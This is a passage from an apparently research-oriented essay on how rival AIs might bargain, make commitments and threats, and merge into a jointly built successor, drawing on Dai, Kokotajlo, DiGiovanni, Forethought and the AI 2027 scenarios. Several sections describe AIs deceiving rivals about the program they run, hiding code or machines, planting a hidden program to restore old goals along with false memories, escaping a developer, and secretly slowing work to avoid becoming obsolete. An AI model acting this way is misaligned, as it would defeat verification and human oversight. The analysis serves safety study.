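Dai has replied that two AIs might not need an explicit formula if each could isolate the part of its neural network that evaluates outcomes. A new agent could then maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. The AIs would probably still have to understand those parts to agree on the weights, for the reasons of scale given above. If an AI's values were too entangled with the rest of its network to isolate, Dai expected it to lose out to AIs that were nearly as intelligent but could merge.

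Dai also expects self-improving AIs to end up with a utility function or some other stable record of their values, because this would protect them against drift and manipulation and make cooperation easier. Even without one, AIs could negotiate over the design of a successor whose values are a compromise between their own. This last reply seems the strongest, since the AIs need only predict roughly what the successor would do. But this kind of compromise is less precise than a weighted sum, so it isn't guaranteed to be efficient.

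If Dai is right, the ability to merge is a source of power that favours agents with simple goals. A paperclip maximiser can state its goal in a sentence, while an agent that represents a human group may have to stand for values the group has not worked out. Such a group would be under pressure to simplify its values, or to fix them too early, to join a winning coalition. However, the universe is large, and existing agents share an interest in preventing competition from stripping down their goals. An agent could also keep its group alive and return resources to it later, a fairly simple goal that still serves complicated values.

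Groups that want to stay in control of their agents face another obstacle to merging them. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change how it works could not merge with one that does not, or with one that answers to different humans. The merged agent would need a single rule about who may switch it off.

The parties could also merge partially by agreeing on a procedure instead of a utility function. When two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose. Neither has to reveal how much they like cake, or trust what the other says about their own preferences. A procedure can cover situations that nobody foresaw during the bargaining, and it leaves each party with some control. But the parties remain separate, so they lose some of the gains from merging and still need a reason to follow the procedure.

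## Who gets how much, and do threats still pay?

Letting one person cut the cake and the other choose works because neither can take the whole cake. Rivals who can fight will compare any offer with what they could win by force. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, accounts for this comparison by using war as the disagreement point.

In the dispute over a prize of 100, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If A gets x, the gains from peace are x − 50 for A and 70 − x for B. The Nash solution maximises the product of these gains, which is largest when they are equal, at x = 60. A therefore gets 60 and B gets 40. Each side receives what war was worth to it plus half of the 20 that peace saves.

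### A reward for being able to hurt

The table shows how the split changes if one or both sides arm before they bargain.

| Change before the bargaining | War is worth (A, B) | Nash split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 30 | 60–40 |
| A raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7 | 60, 20 | 70–30 |
| A builds a weapon that adds 10 to B's cost of war | 50, 20 | 65–35 |
| Both sides build such a weapon | 40, 20 | 60–40 |

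The weapon in the third row makes war worse for B without helping A win, yet A gains 5 points from having it, even if A never fires it.

Suppose the weapon costs 3. If B has none, buying it leaves A with 62 instead of 60. If B already has one, buying it leaves A with 57 instead of 55. The same reasoning applies to B, so both sides buy the weapon, return to the 60–40 split and end up 3 points poorer. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and perfect enforcement of the later bargain would not solve it, because both sides buy their weapons before they bargain. The parties could instead agree to bargain as though neither had armed, but the side with the better weapons would have to accept that. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes the general point that the result of any bargain depends heavily on how much power each side has and on what happens if they fail to agree, and that both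 can change over time.

### Racing to commit first

A need not accept 60, since both sides prefer any share for A between 50 and 70 to war. Suppose A irrevocably binds itself to fight unless it gets 69. If B learns this before making any commitment, it must choose between 31 in peace and 30 in war, so it gives in. But B could have bound itself first and left A with 51. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how the advantage of committing first can push agents to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully.

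The standard model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can keep going or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which both drivers get −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then either swerve and get 1 or crash and get −9. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

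Kokotajlo is concerned with agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such an agent gives in to credible threats, and makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in. The outcome depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment before choosing, and that need not be the agent that acts later.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash solution gives. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Years later they meet and go to war.

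The two rules can give very similar results. In the previous section's dispute over wild animals, the Nash solution gave the welfarists 33.3 and the ecologists 88.9, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 33.5 and 88.8. If the welfarists have bound themselves to fight unless they get 33.5, and the ecologists unless they get 88.9, no outcome satisfies both and they go to war, even though the two solutions differ by at most 0.2 points for either side.

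Such threats and fights may be fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that an AI could make a lifelong commitment by editing its own code, and that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against than any human. He was not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thought the stakes high enough to justify much more work on them.

### Would smart agents avoid the crash?

Agents clever enough to make binding commitments may still fall into this trap. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but argues that the usual reasons for confidence are weak. A war can leave both sides worse off even if each had good reason, given its beliefs, to take the risk.

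For example, suppose each driver in Chicken thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will dare. Daring is then worth 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 5 = 3.6, and swerving is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8, so both dare and both get −9. Daring is better for any driver who thinks the other's chance of daring is below one in six.

Two AIs that can read each other's code may still make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains how this could happen even if both can make fully credible conditional commitments and have no secrets about their strength. B could read A's program before choosing its own, but A might expect any rival that looks first to be willing to give way, and write its program to demand more from such a rival. B could instead commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand if the two demands clash, but A has the same reason to demand more from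 that kind of program. B may therefore prefer a program that never gives way, if it is willing to risk conflict.

Two agents might also reach compatible demands if they reason alike, because each could then treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that all capable agents would reason so similarly. Even agents that accept the same theory of rational choice can see a situation differently or start from different evidence.

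Most of game theory predicts that players will reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni prefers to ask what the agents are likely to believe about each other, because an agent that learns enough to reach an equilibrium may reach one that is worse for it. Past behaviour is a poor guide to those beliefs if the stakes were lower then. This doesn't make conflict inevitable, but it means that intelligence alone can't rule it out.

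*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, proposes a way to limit the damage when two sides make incompatible demands. Each side commits to a demand without looking at the other's. If the demands add up to more than 100 per cent, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it was willing to leave. It also destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 per cent, each ends up with 47, a small loss, but the damage grows quickly as demands rise. In a case from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent before either can check what the other has done. Under the proposed rule, each would keep only 20 per cent.

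The post now opens by reporting a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might decide to give in to any rival that bound itself without knowing the agent would give in. This exception lets rivals win by committing blindly, which brings back the race to commit first. An agent might still adopt it because it seems harmless, since it can't encourage a rival that doesn't know about it.

### Which causes of conflict would remain

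In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon's explanations to classify the possible causes of war between rational agents. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with broad abilities at least comparable to a person's. The table shows which of these causes would disappear if the agents could prove what they know and bind themselves to agreements.

| Cause | Example | Would disclosure and commitment cure it? |
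|---|---|---|
| Private information | One side underestimates how hard the other will fight | Yes, if both can prove their strength without giving away too much |
| Inability to commit | A rising power cannot promise restraint | Yes |
| An indivisible prize | Two countries claim one holy site | Yes, if both bind themselves to accept a lottery |
| Both settle for a poor outcome when a better one is stable | Two hunters each chase a hare because each expects the other to | Not necessarily, but Clifton thinks this unlikely |
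| Incompatible demands | Both drivers dare in Chicken | No |
| Fear that others punish cooperation | An agent submits DefectBot because it expects its rival to punish FairBot | No, but Clifton considers this implausible |
| Preferences that favour conflict | An agent enjoys its rival's losses | No |

Even the curable causes might persist for a while. Early AIs could start a destructive war before they are able to inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. An AI that paused to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals. In the far future, finding out how willing a complex civilisation is to fight might require simulations that use a lot of computing power. Partial progress could also make things worse, since an agent whose threats become more credible may make more of them.

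Spite, the last cause in the table, shrinks the range of possible bargains. Suppose A and B each lose half a point of utility for every point the other gets. A would then need at least 56.7 points of the prize to prefer peace, and B would need at least 36.7, so the range of shares for A that both prefer to war would narrow from 20 points to less than 7. If each cared as much about the other's loss as about its own gain, no bargain would be better for both than war. Clifton thinks such extreme spite is unlikely but warns that training could produce milder forms, for example by selecting the AIs that score highest relative to their opponents.

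### Making a clash less costly

If some clashes are unavoidable, rivals can try to make them less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, whatever strategies they would have used, and makes at least one better off in some cases. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or predict how the original bargaining would have ended.

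The idea grew out of surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing them in 2016. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal also starts to care about preventing something harmless, such as computer simulations of clouds. It responds to a threat to simulate clouds just as it would to a threat against the people it represents. If the cloud threat takes slightly fewer resources or is slightly more effective, an extortionist will choose it, and nobody suffers if it is carried out.

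In another version, A and B would hold the lottery that Powell described, which has the same odds as war, only if their demands clashed. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses this as an example of instructions that two parties could give to the agents representing them.

But if a clash does less harm, each side may demand more. Suppose the drivers in Chicken made crashes less harmful, raising the payoff from −9 to −2, and changed nothing else. Each driver would then do better by daring whenever the other's chance of daring was below two in five, instead of one in six. There might be more crashes, and a driver who would have swerved might face a bolder opponent.

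Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by improving the other outcomes too. In their example, B has a third option, Concede, which gives A 8 and B 0 whatever A does. B would never choose it alone, because swerving always gives B more. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and reveal them at the same time, and they bind themselves to actions and payments that produce the results in the right-hand column.

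| What the players choose | Original payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A gives B 3 of its 8 points. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players rank gambles as before, and the threshold for daring is still one in six. If they play as they would have played the old game, neither can lose by switching to the new one. To preserve the incentives, they must still crash with probability 5/12 when both write "dare".

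Programs that read each other can also achieve such improvements by renegotiating, as DiGiovanni and colleagues describe. If two of these programs make clashing demands, they check whether both would accept the same better outcome. If not, they act as they would have done anyway. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each user gets 3 from their favourite time, 1 from the other user's favourite and 0 if they don't meet. A third time gives both users 1. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite, the users don't meet, but assistants that renegotiate can fall back on the third time.

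A user gets 1 from the third time, the same as from giving in, so offering this fallback doesn't reward the other side for refusing to yield. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, players have no reason to refuse to renegotiate at least this far. The result guarantees each player the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. The value of this guarantee depends on the dispute. If A and B can divide a prize of 100 however they like, the worst efficient outcome for either is to get nothing, so the guarantee rules out mutual ruin but not an ordinary war that leaves them with 50 and 30.

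The assumptions are strong. Each player must believe that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and must be able to verify what the other's program would have demanded against a different opponent. Even then, players may raise their original demands because they know a safer fallback exists. DiGiovanni's agenda discusses several conditions that might prevent this, but it is still unclear which one the other side would insist on.

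The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each of seven sizes and found that letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make choosing among the improvements harder, because they can shift the gains from one player to the other. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements in most cases, but worries that an early, hasty commitment could rule them out.

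### Threats that destroy value

Threats can still work under safe Pareto improvements. The main versions leave each side's bargaining power unchanged, which DiGiovanni counts as an advantage because neither side has to give anything up to join. An extortionist can still extract concessions from a target with a surrogate goal, but carrying out the threat does less damage.

*Convergence and Compromise* treats such damage as one of the main dangers in a future built on trade between groups with different values. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. An ordinary trade, by contrast, leaves both sides better off by their own standards.

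How much harm carried-out threats do depends on the moral view. Suppose groups spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats. On a view where each unit spent this way is 100 times as bad as an ordinary unit is good, the harm outweighs the good from the other 99 per cent, so the future is worse than nothing. On a view where good and bad count equally, the loss is only about 2 per cent of the possible value. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

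Forethought says it has not looked deeply into threats, and that researchers avoid publishing much about them because doing so could make threats more likely. It recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices. But groups that profit from threats have an obvious reason to reject a legal system that reliably prevented them, and Forethought doubts that all groups would agree to one.

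### Agreeing before anyone knows who would win

Threats matter less if the parties make a deal before they know who will be strong. Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of winning all 100 units of a resource, and each values any amount at its square root. The gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to each, while a guaranteed 50 units is worth √50 ≈ 7.07. Both would rather share, even if the contest used up none of the resources.

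Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own progress. In its example, whichever country gains a decisive advantage controls 10,000 units of resources, and the other gets 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so each values an increase from 10 units to 100 as much as an increase from 100 to 1,000. If each has an even chance of winning, competing is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

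At even odds, 9,800 units remain to share after each country receives the smallest amount it would accept. If one country's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, only 6,016 remain, and at 99 per cent only 879. Nobody knows which country will pull ahead, but any news that moves the odds away from even shrinks the gains from a deal, so waiting reduces them on average. The stronger country may still want to hold out, since waiting tends to improve its relative position, but the weaker one can offer it a larger share to sign now.

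The main objection is that the parties would make huge, possibly irreversible decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People who traded away claims to distant stars might make the same mistake and have no way to earn the wealth back.

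Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10 per cent of their eventual share, and adding clauses that cancel badly judged deals. Countries could also sign for a fixed term. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But a country that had grown stronger by the time of the review could demand better terms, so countries might race to gain strength beforehand.

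Forethought considers resource-sharing deals between major powers the most promising kind of early deal, but also the hardest to achieve. In its example, a country would rather break an equal split than keep it once its chance of taking everything rises above about 92 per cent, and by then the other country may be too weak to stop it.

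## How would rivals build a joint successor and hand power to it?

In a joint successor, rival countries put everything they have into one machine that carries out their resource-sharing deal. The main attraction is that neither country then has forces of its own, or any other means, to break the deal.

As Dai argued in *trade or merge?*, a merger also spares the rivals the continuing costs of trade. They have to check only once, while building the new machine, that it will pursue the merged utility function.

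Dai thought a new machine would be much easier to check than an existing AI, probably because an existing AI has had time to prepare. It could show its rival one program while running another, or keep part of itself on a computer the rival has never seen. If the two sides start with empty hardware and watch every component and line of code go in, neither has had a chance to hide anything there beforehand. They must still understand what they install, which is feasible for a short program but much harder for a large neural network.

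### Secure joint construction

Dai later suggested the name "secure joint construction" for building a machine while every party watches, so that each knows what the machine will run. One AI proposes a decision procedure, the other makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree. They then use secure joint construction to build a machine that follows the procedure, transfer all their resources to the machine, and shut themselves down.

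Two AIs that wanted to stay separate might need the same technique. An AI could prove which program it runs by rebuilding itself from scratch while its rival watches. Dai therefore suspected that reading each other's code and merging depend on the same technology and can achieve the same things. If he is right, program games are no easier for rivals who find a merger too hard to verify.

When a sceptic asked for a version simple enough to program, Dai described a game:

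1. Each player sends a program to a construction service.
2. The service builds one machine for each different program it receives, so two identical programs produce a single machine.
3. Each player decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine running its program. If it does, the machine makes all its moves from then on.
4. The machines, and any players who kept their resources, play an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

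Let J be a program that cooperates if every player has submitted J and transferred its resources, and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit J and transfer their resources, the service builds one machine that plays for both of them. The machine cooperates on both sides, so A and B each get a payoff of 2.

Suppose B sticks to this plan and A looks for a higher payoff. A could submit J but keep its resources, hoping to betray a machine that cooperates. But J detects that A has transferred nothing and defects on B's behalf, so A gets at most 1. A could also submit a different program. The service then builds two machines, J again defects for B, and A gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so submitting J and transferring everything is an equilibrium.

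A player that transfers its resources takes little risk in this game. If A transfers its resources but B refuses and defects, A's machine defects too, and A gets the same payoff of 1 it would have got by keeping its resources and defecting. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and J, like CliqueBot, works only if the players submit identical text. Its advantage over CliqueBot is that nobody has to establish what an existing rival is actually running.

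The game assumes an honest construction service, but real rivals would have to build the successor themselves or trust someone else to do it. It also assumes that each player transfers its resources instantly. A country's data centres, factories and weapons would take months or years to hand over, and either side could change its mind during that time.

### Rewriting two agents instead of building a third

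The parties could instead keep their own machines and each rewrite itself to pursue the merged utility function. Dai thought this would work as well as a merger if someone, such as a third party that both sides trust, could verify and enforce the change. A society of AIs might combine this way, group by group, until only two were left. No third party would then remain, so the process might stop short of a singleton.

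*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines when an AI would agree to change its utility function. The AI must expect the change to produce more of what it values now, normally because others will treat it better afterwards. Those others must also be able to see at least part of its utility function, or they would have no reason to treat it differently. A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker could meet these conditions by each giving equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. Each might then expect more of the product it originally valued than it would get if the two were enemies.

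However, each rival would do better still by only appearing to change its goals. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that rewrites its goals but first hides a program that will later restore the old ones. It could also give itself false memories so that it no longer knew about the program and would answer its partner's questions honestly but incorrectly. A rewritten AI would therefore have its own reasons to search for such a program, and the effort of searching makes the arrangement less attractive.

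Reputation also gives an AI less reason to keep its promises if it can rewrite itself. After cheating one partner, it could visibly change its goals and win the next partner's trust.

Even a sincere change can end badly. Suppose the two AIs have adopted equal weights when they meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values. Say war would leave 60 units each of paperclips and thumbtacks, while joining the newcomer would yield 300 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the shared utility function, war is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 and joining is worth 0.5 × 300 = 150, so both AIs join. The former paperclip maker has helped to abolish paperclips, although each change looked like an improvement when it agreed to it.

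Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maker should have made the first change only on the condition that it would never change its goals again unless the result was also better by its original utility function. A joint successor with equal weights would be open to the same offer, and could accept it without changing its goals. Its designers would need a condition that also covered its deals with outsiders.

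A joint successor avoids the danger of hidden programs in the old agents as long as those agents shut down, because a program hidden in a dismantled machine has nothing left to restore. A copy hidden elsewhere could still be dangerous, and the most detailed accounts of how a handover might work return to this problem.

### Two fictional handovers

Those accounts are fiction, written to explore a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they describe much of the result as guesswork. The story is a useful worked example of the mechanism, but it is not evidence that anyone would use it.

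In one of AI 2027's two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs have filled both countries with new weapons by 2029. The AIs propose replacing themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, and tell the humans that it will want both countries to flourish. They design the new system and its hardware together. Under international monitoring, both countries replace all the chips that ran their old AIs. The deal is a real compromise between the two AIs, but their makers never intended either AI's goals.

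In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues treat designing a joint successor and handing power to it as separate problems. They consider the design impossible today but expect it to be easy once developers can reliably give a superintelligence the goals they choose. An AI that faithfully follows its developer's rulebook should also follow a treaty. The handover would still be tricky, because each side has to make sure the other is really replacing its machines.

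A later story, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives much more attention to the handover. Its three main AIs are Elara-3, which works for the United States; Deep-2, which has gained great influence in China; and Agent-4, which has escaped from its American developer and persuaded more than a dozen governments to run it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 secretly threaten Elara-3 with war, then offer to leave Earth alone in return for a share of space. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 25 per cent, and Elara-3 keeps 25 per cent for America and its allies.

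Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three quarters of space even though they estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Elara-3 cares about the deaths a war would cause, and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. This is the problem of threats from the previous section. A joint successor would faithfully enforce all the terms, including any that one side won by threatening harm.

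The three AIs design another Consensus-1 to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and their secret division of space. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and they plan to make "treaty-compliant" chips that can run nothing else. They expect it to take almost a year to make enough of them. Until then, the parties rely on crude measures that inspectors can confirm by looking. They shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, which makes it impossible to train new AIs on them. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared computers and hope to keep them below 5 per cent of the total.

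The world economy falls into disarray, and some people want to abandon the treaty. Conditions improve once auditors get tamper-resistant devices that show whether a server is training an AI, because the cables can then be reconnected. The first new chips arrive in the spring, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. Its designers are fairly confident, but not certain, that it will honour their division of space.

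The story's author thinks the deal could plausibly collapse that year and lead to a world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty that served many nations, but both ran into problems. The author couldn't tell whether the problems reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination. Since the idea came from *AI 2027*, its reuse in the later story adds little independent support.

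### Replacing the machines in stages

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a gradual handover would put an attacker at a disadvantage, though the process may seem to expose a party that has given up part of its strength. If a side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it must fight all its rival's machines and also the 30 per cent of its own that now obey the treaty.

Suppose each side has a strength of 100 and has handed 30 per cent of it to the joint successor. A side that defects has 70 left and faces 130, which is the other side's 100 plus the 30 it has already handed over. When the sides start out equal, even a small transfer puts a defector at a disadvantage.

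An unequal pair takes longer to reach this point. If A has a strength of 60 and B has 40, then after A replaces a fraction f of its machines, it has 60(1 − f) left and faces 40 + 60f. These are equal at 50 when f is one sixth. Until then, A could break the deal and outmatch everyone who opposed it. At 30 per cent, A would be outmatched, with 42 against 58. In general, if A's strength is a and B's is b, A stays ahead until it has replaced a fraction (a − b)/(2a) of its machines.

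| Strength of A and B | Fraction A must replace before it loses its lead |
|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | None |
| 60 and 40 | 17% |
| 80 and 20 | 38% |
| 90 and 10 | 44% |

The fraction is always below one half, however strong A is. It also doesn't depend on how much B has converted, because all of B's machines, converted or not, would fight A if A defected. The stronger side could therefore go first. If A converts one sixth of its machines while B waits, B is no more likely to win than before, because its 40 would still face 60. After that, neither side can outmatch the other by defecting.

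A side with less than half the strength might still gamble on war. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, and return to the dispute over a prize of 100 in which each side loses 10 by fighting. At the start, war is worth 50 to A, and the Nash bargain gives it 60. Once 30 per cent of A's machines have been replaced, its chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.42, and war is worth only 32. So if A prefers the bargain at the start, its preference grows as more of its machines are replaced.

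On these assumptions, the critical moment in the handover is the beginning. A will soon lose the power to insist on its 60, so it must be confident by then that the successor will deliver it. The middle of the handover is not especially dangerous.

The calculation depends on several simplifications:

- **Strength adds up.** A surprise attack could upset the sum by destroying machines before they can fight. If A could wipe out half of B's strength at a stroke, then even with equal strengths A would stay ahead until it had replaced a quarter of its own machines.
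- **The replaced machines fight the defector at once.** They may stand on A's territory and use A's electricity. If A could simply switch them off, then in the 60–40 case it would keep its lead until it had replaced a third of them, not a sixth.
- **The replaced machines are typical.** A would prefer to hand over its least useful ones. If the first 30 per cent carried only 10 per cent of its strength, equally matched sides would stand at 90 against 110 after a defection, not 70 against 130.

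Most important, the successor has to be loyal to the treaty. Suppose two equally strong sides have each handed 30 per cent of their power to the successor, but A has secretly designed it to favour A. A then controls all of its original power plus 30 per cent of B's, while B is left with 70 per cent of its own. The power held by the successor, which should protect an honest party, now helps A, and each further step makes B weaker. A staged handover can deter a party from backing out, but it can't make up for a failure to check the successor's design.

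### Resources held back

Either side could also hide some of its machines. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this to become riskier as the handover proceeds, because the successor would control most of that side's country and search it for hidden machines. If A kept back 5 of its 100 machines until the handover was complete, those 5 would face the successor's 195.

That comparison assumes the hidden part stays small, but a secret project might improve its AI until a few machines could do the work of many. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, and a one-year handover would be over long before then.

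The estimate could fail if someone found a far more efficient way to build AI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, asked what would keep a deal stable if both governments knew how to run a superintelligence on little hardware. Each could then run many of them without the other's knowledge. Counting computers alone also would not show how much harm an AI could do, because some dangers don't depend on chips. In the multi-company story, for example, Agent-4 has worked with terrorist groups on biological weapons.

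### Would the AIs want a successor?

In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen doubts that the scenario's two AIs would build their joint successor, Consensus-1. The American AI is much more capable, so the Chinese one might not be able to tell whether its partner was deceiving it about the design. Gatlen compares this to the used car market. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay less for either, and an AI that can't check the successor will want better terms to compensate for the risk. The stronger AI may be unwilling to accept those terms, even if it is honest.

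This objection is hard to answer by adjusting the shares, because if the weaker AI cannot check the design at all, a promise of 40 per cent is no more reliable than a promise of 10. The weaker AI might insist on a design simple enough for it to understand, even if a more complex one would be more capable. It has some leverage if it can still do great damage, and Gatlen thought the Chinese AI probably could, for example by getting China to threaten or bomb American data centres.

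An AI might also fear that the successor would turn out to have the wrong values by accident. In *AI 2027*, an earlier American AI called Agent-4 takes about a month to design a successor that serves its interests. Gatlen put the chance that Agent-4 would be satisfied so quickly at only 21 per cent, and guessed that copying an AI's values accurately into another system would probably take more than a year. If Agent-4 wasn't satisfied, it might secretly work more slowly to avoid making itself obsolete. A joint successor would be harder to design, because it has to be faithful to both rivals. Gatlen's figures are openly based on intuition, but the incentive behind them seems real, because a superintelligence has as much reason as its human makers to worry about what a more powerful machine will do.

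Gatlen's alternative is a lottery. Suppose that a fight would have a 0.5 chance of destroying both AIs, a 0.4 chance of the American AI winning, and a 0.1 chance of the Chinese AI winning. They could instead agree to delete one at random, giving the American AI a 0.8 chance of survival and the Chinese AI a 0.2 chance. This would double each AI's chance of survival without requiring them to combine their values. But the loser would still have to submit to deletion, and Gatlen saw no way to guarantee this without a more powerful third party.

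Using secure joint construction, the two AIs could build a machine that receives all their resources, picks a winner at random and then works only for that AI. The loser could not back out, because by then it would own nothing. The designers would not have to weigh one set of values against another, but they would still have to put the winner's values into the machine correctly and convince both sides that the draw was fair.

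### A consensus superintelligence for America and China

Some people would like governments to arrange a merger before rival superintelligences exist. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), posted on an online forum in March, summarised Forethought's case for early deals. A reader called OscarD replied with a more ambitious idea, that America and China should jointly produce a "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good".

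OscarD worried that two separate powers spreading into space might fight, threaten each other or use up resources in a race to claim them. A single superintelligence could instead give each country's values some influence over its decisions, like parties in a parliament. Trading off the two sets of values inside one agent would be easier than negotiating between two. The joint project would not need a separate enforcer, and it might also end the race to build superintelligence first, which would leave more time and money for safety.

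In the version OscarD preferred, the two governments would agree on a few moral principles, or only on a process of moral reflection, instead of fixing the compromise in advance. They would train the AI on many Western and Chinese texts, then let it act as it saw fit. Each government presumably believes its own outlook is right, so each should expect a fair process to confirm it.

This is a bet like the one Alice and Bob made about the colour of their cake. Suppose each government is 80 per cent sure that the AI will side with it and use all 100 units of resources accordingly. Each then expects 80 units, compared with 50 from an equal split. Both are keen to sign, but their expectations add up to 160 units, so at least one is too optimistic. The side that was wrong would want to withdraw, and the joint successor would make that impossible. Some governments might see this as a reason not to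 sign.

Another reader, Will Aldred, recognised the proposal as a values handshake and added that a united America and China would be in a stronger position if they ever met aliens. OscarD admitted the proposal was far outside what politicians would currently discuss, but didn't think it was much less feasible than a treaty to share out resources.

MichaelDickens objected to the timing, arguing that if the two countries were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely. They could decide together what it should do once they knew how to make it do anything reliably. That order seems right. A joint project removes the pressure to race, but the countries would still have to learn how to give a superintelligence the values in the agreement. If the designers get that wrong, both countries lose and have no independent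 power left to correct the mistake.

Waiting is also risky, because the agreement to wait may collapse. Astral Codex Ten points to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project now recommends a course between an immediate merger and an indefinite ban. In *AI 2040*, America and China keep separate AIs, inspect each other's data centres and raise the permitted level of AI capability together. They put AIs in charge of matters such as nuclear weapons only when they are very sure the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040. By then, different countries' AIs may have different values and bargain with each other over any conflicts.

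Until that point, the plan is meant to keep everything reversible. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that if the deal broke down, both countries should lose the computing power they had built under it. Otherwise they would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or America could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its centres in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed. The plan puts the chance that anything like it will happen at 5 to 20 per cent.

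## How could each side check what the other is really running?

In the *AI 2040* plan, America and China keep separate AIs for years and inspect each other's data centres. Suppose A gives B a file and says that it is the program controlling A's weapons. Before B can rely on the file, it needs answers to four questions:

- Is the file a true copy of A's program?
- Is A's hardware running that program now?
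- Will the hardware still be running it next month?
- Does A have other machines elsewhere that run something else?

The theory of program games assumes that each side can see the program the other is really running, but FairBot's proof is worthless if a different program controls A's weapons. In an online discussion of conflict between AIs, a reader asked how to tell a true copy from a fake. One of the researchers replied that they knew of no paper on program games that really dealt with the problem. Advanced AIs might find ways to check each other that people can't foresee, but they might equally find new ways to deceive each other.

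Joint construction would spare B only the first question, since B would still have to understand the new machine and look for hidden ones.

### What B can learn from the code

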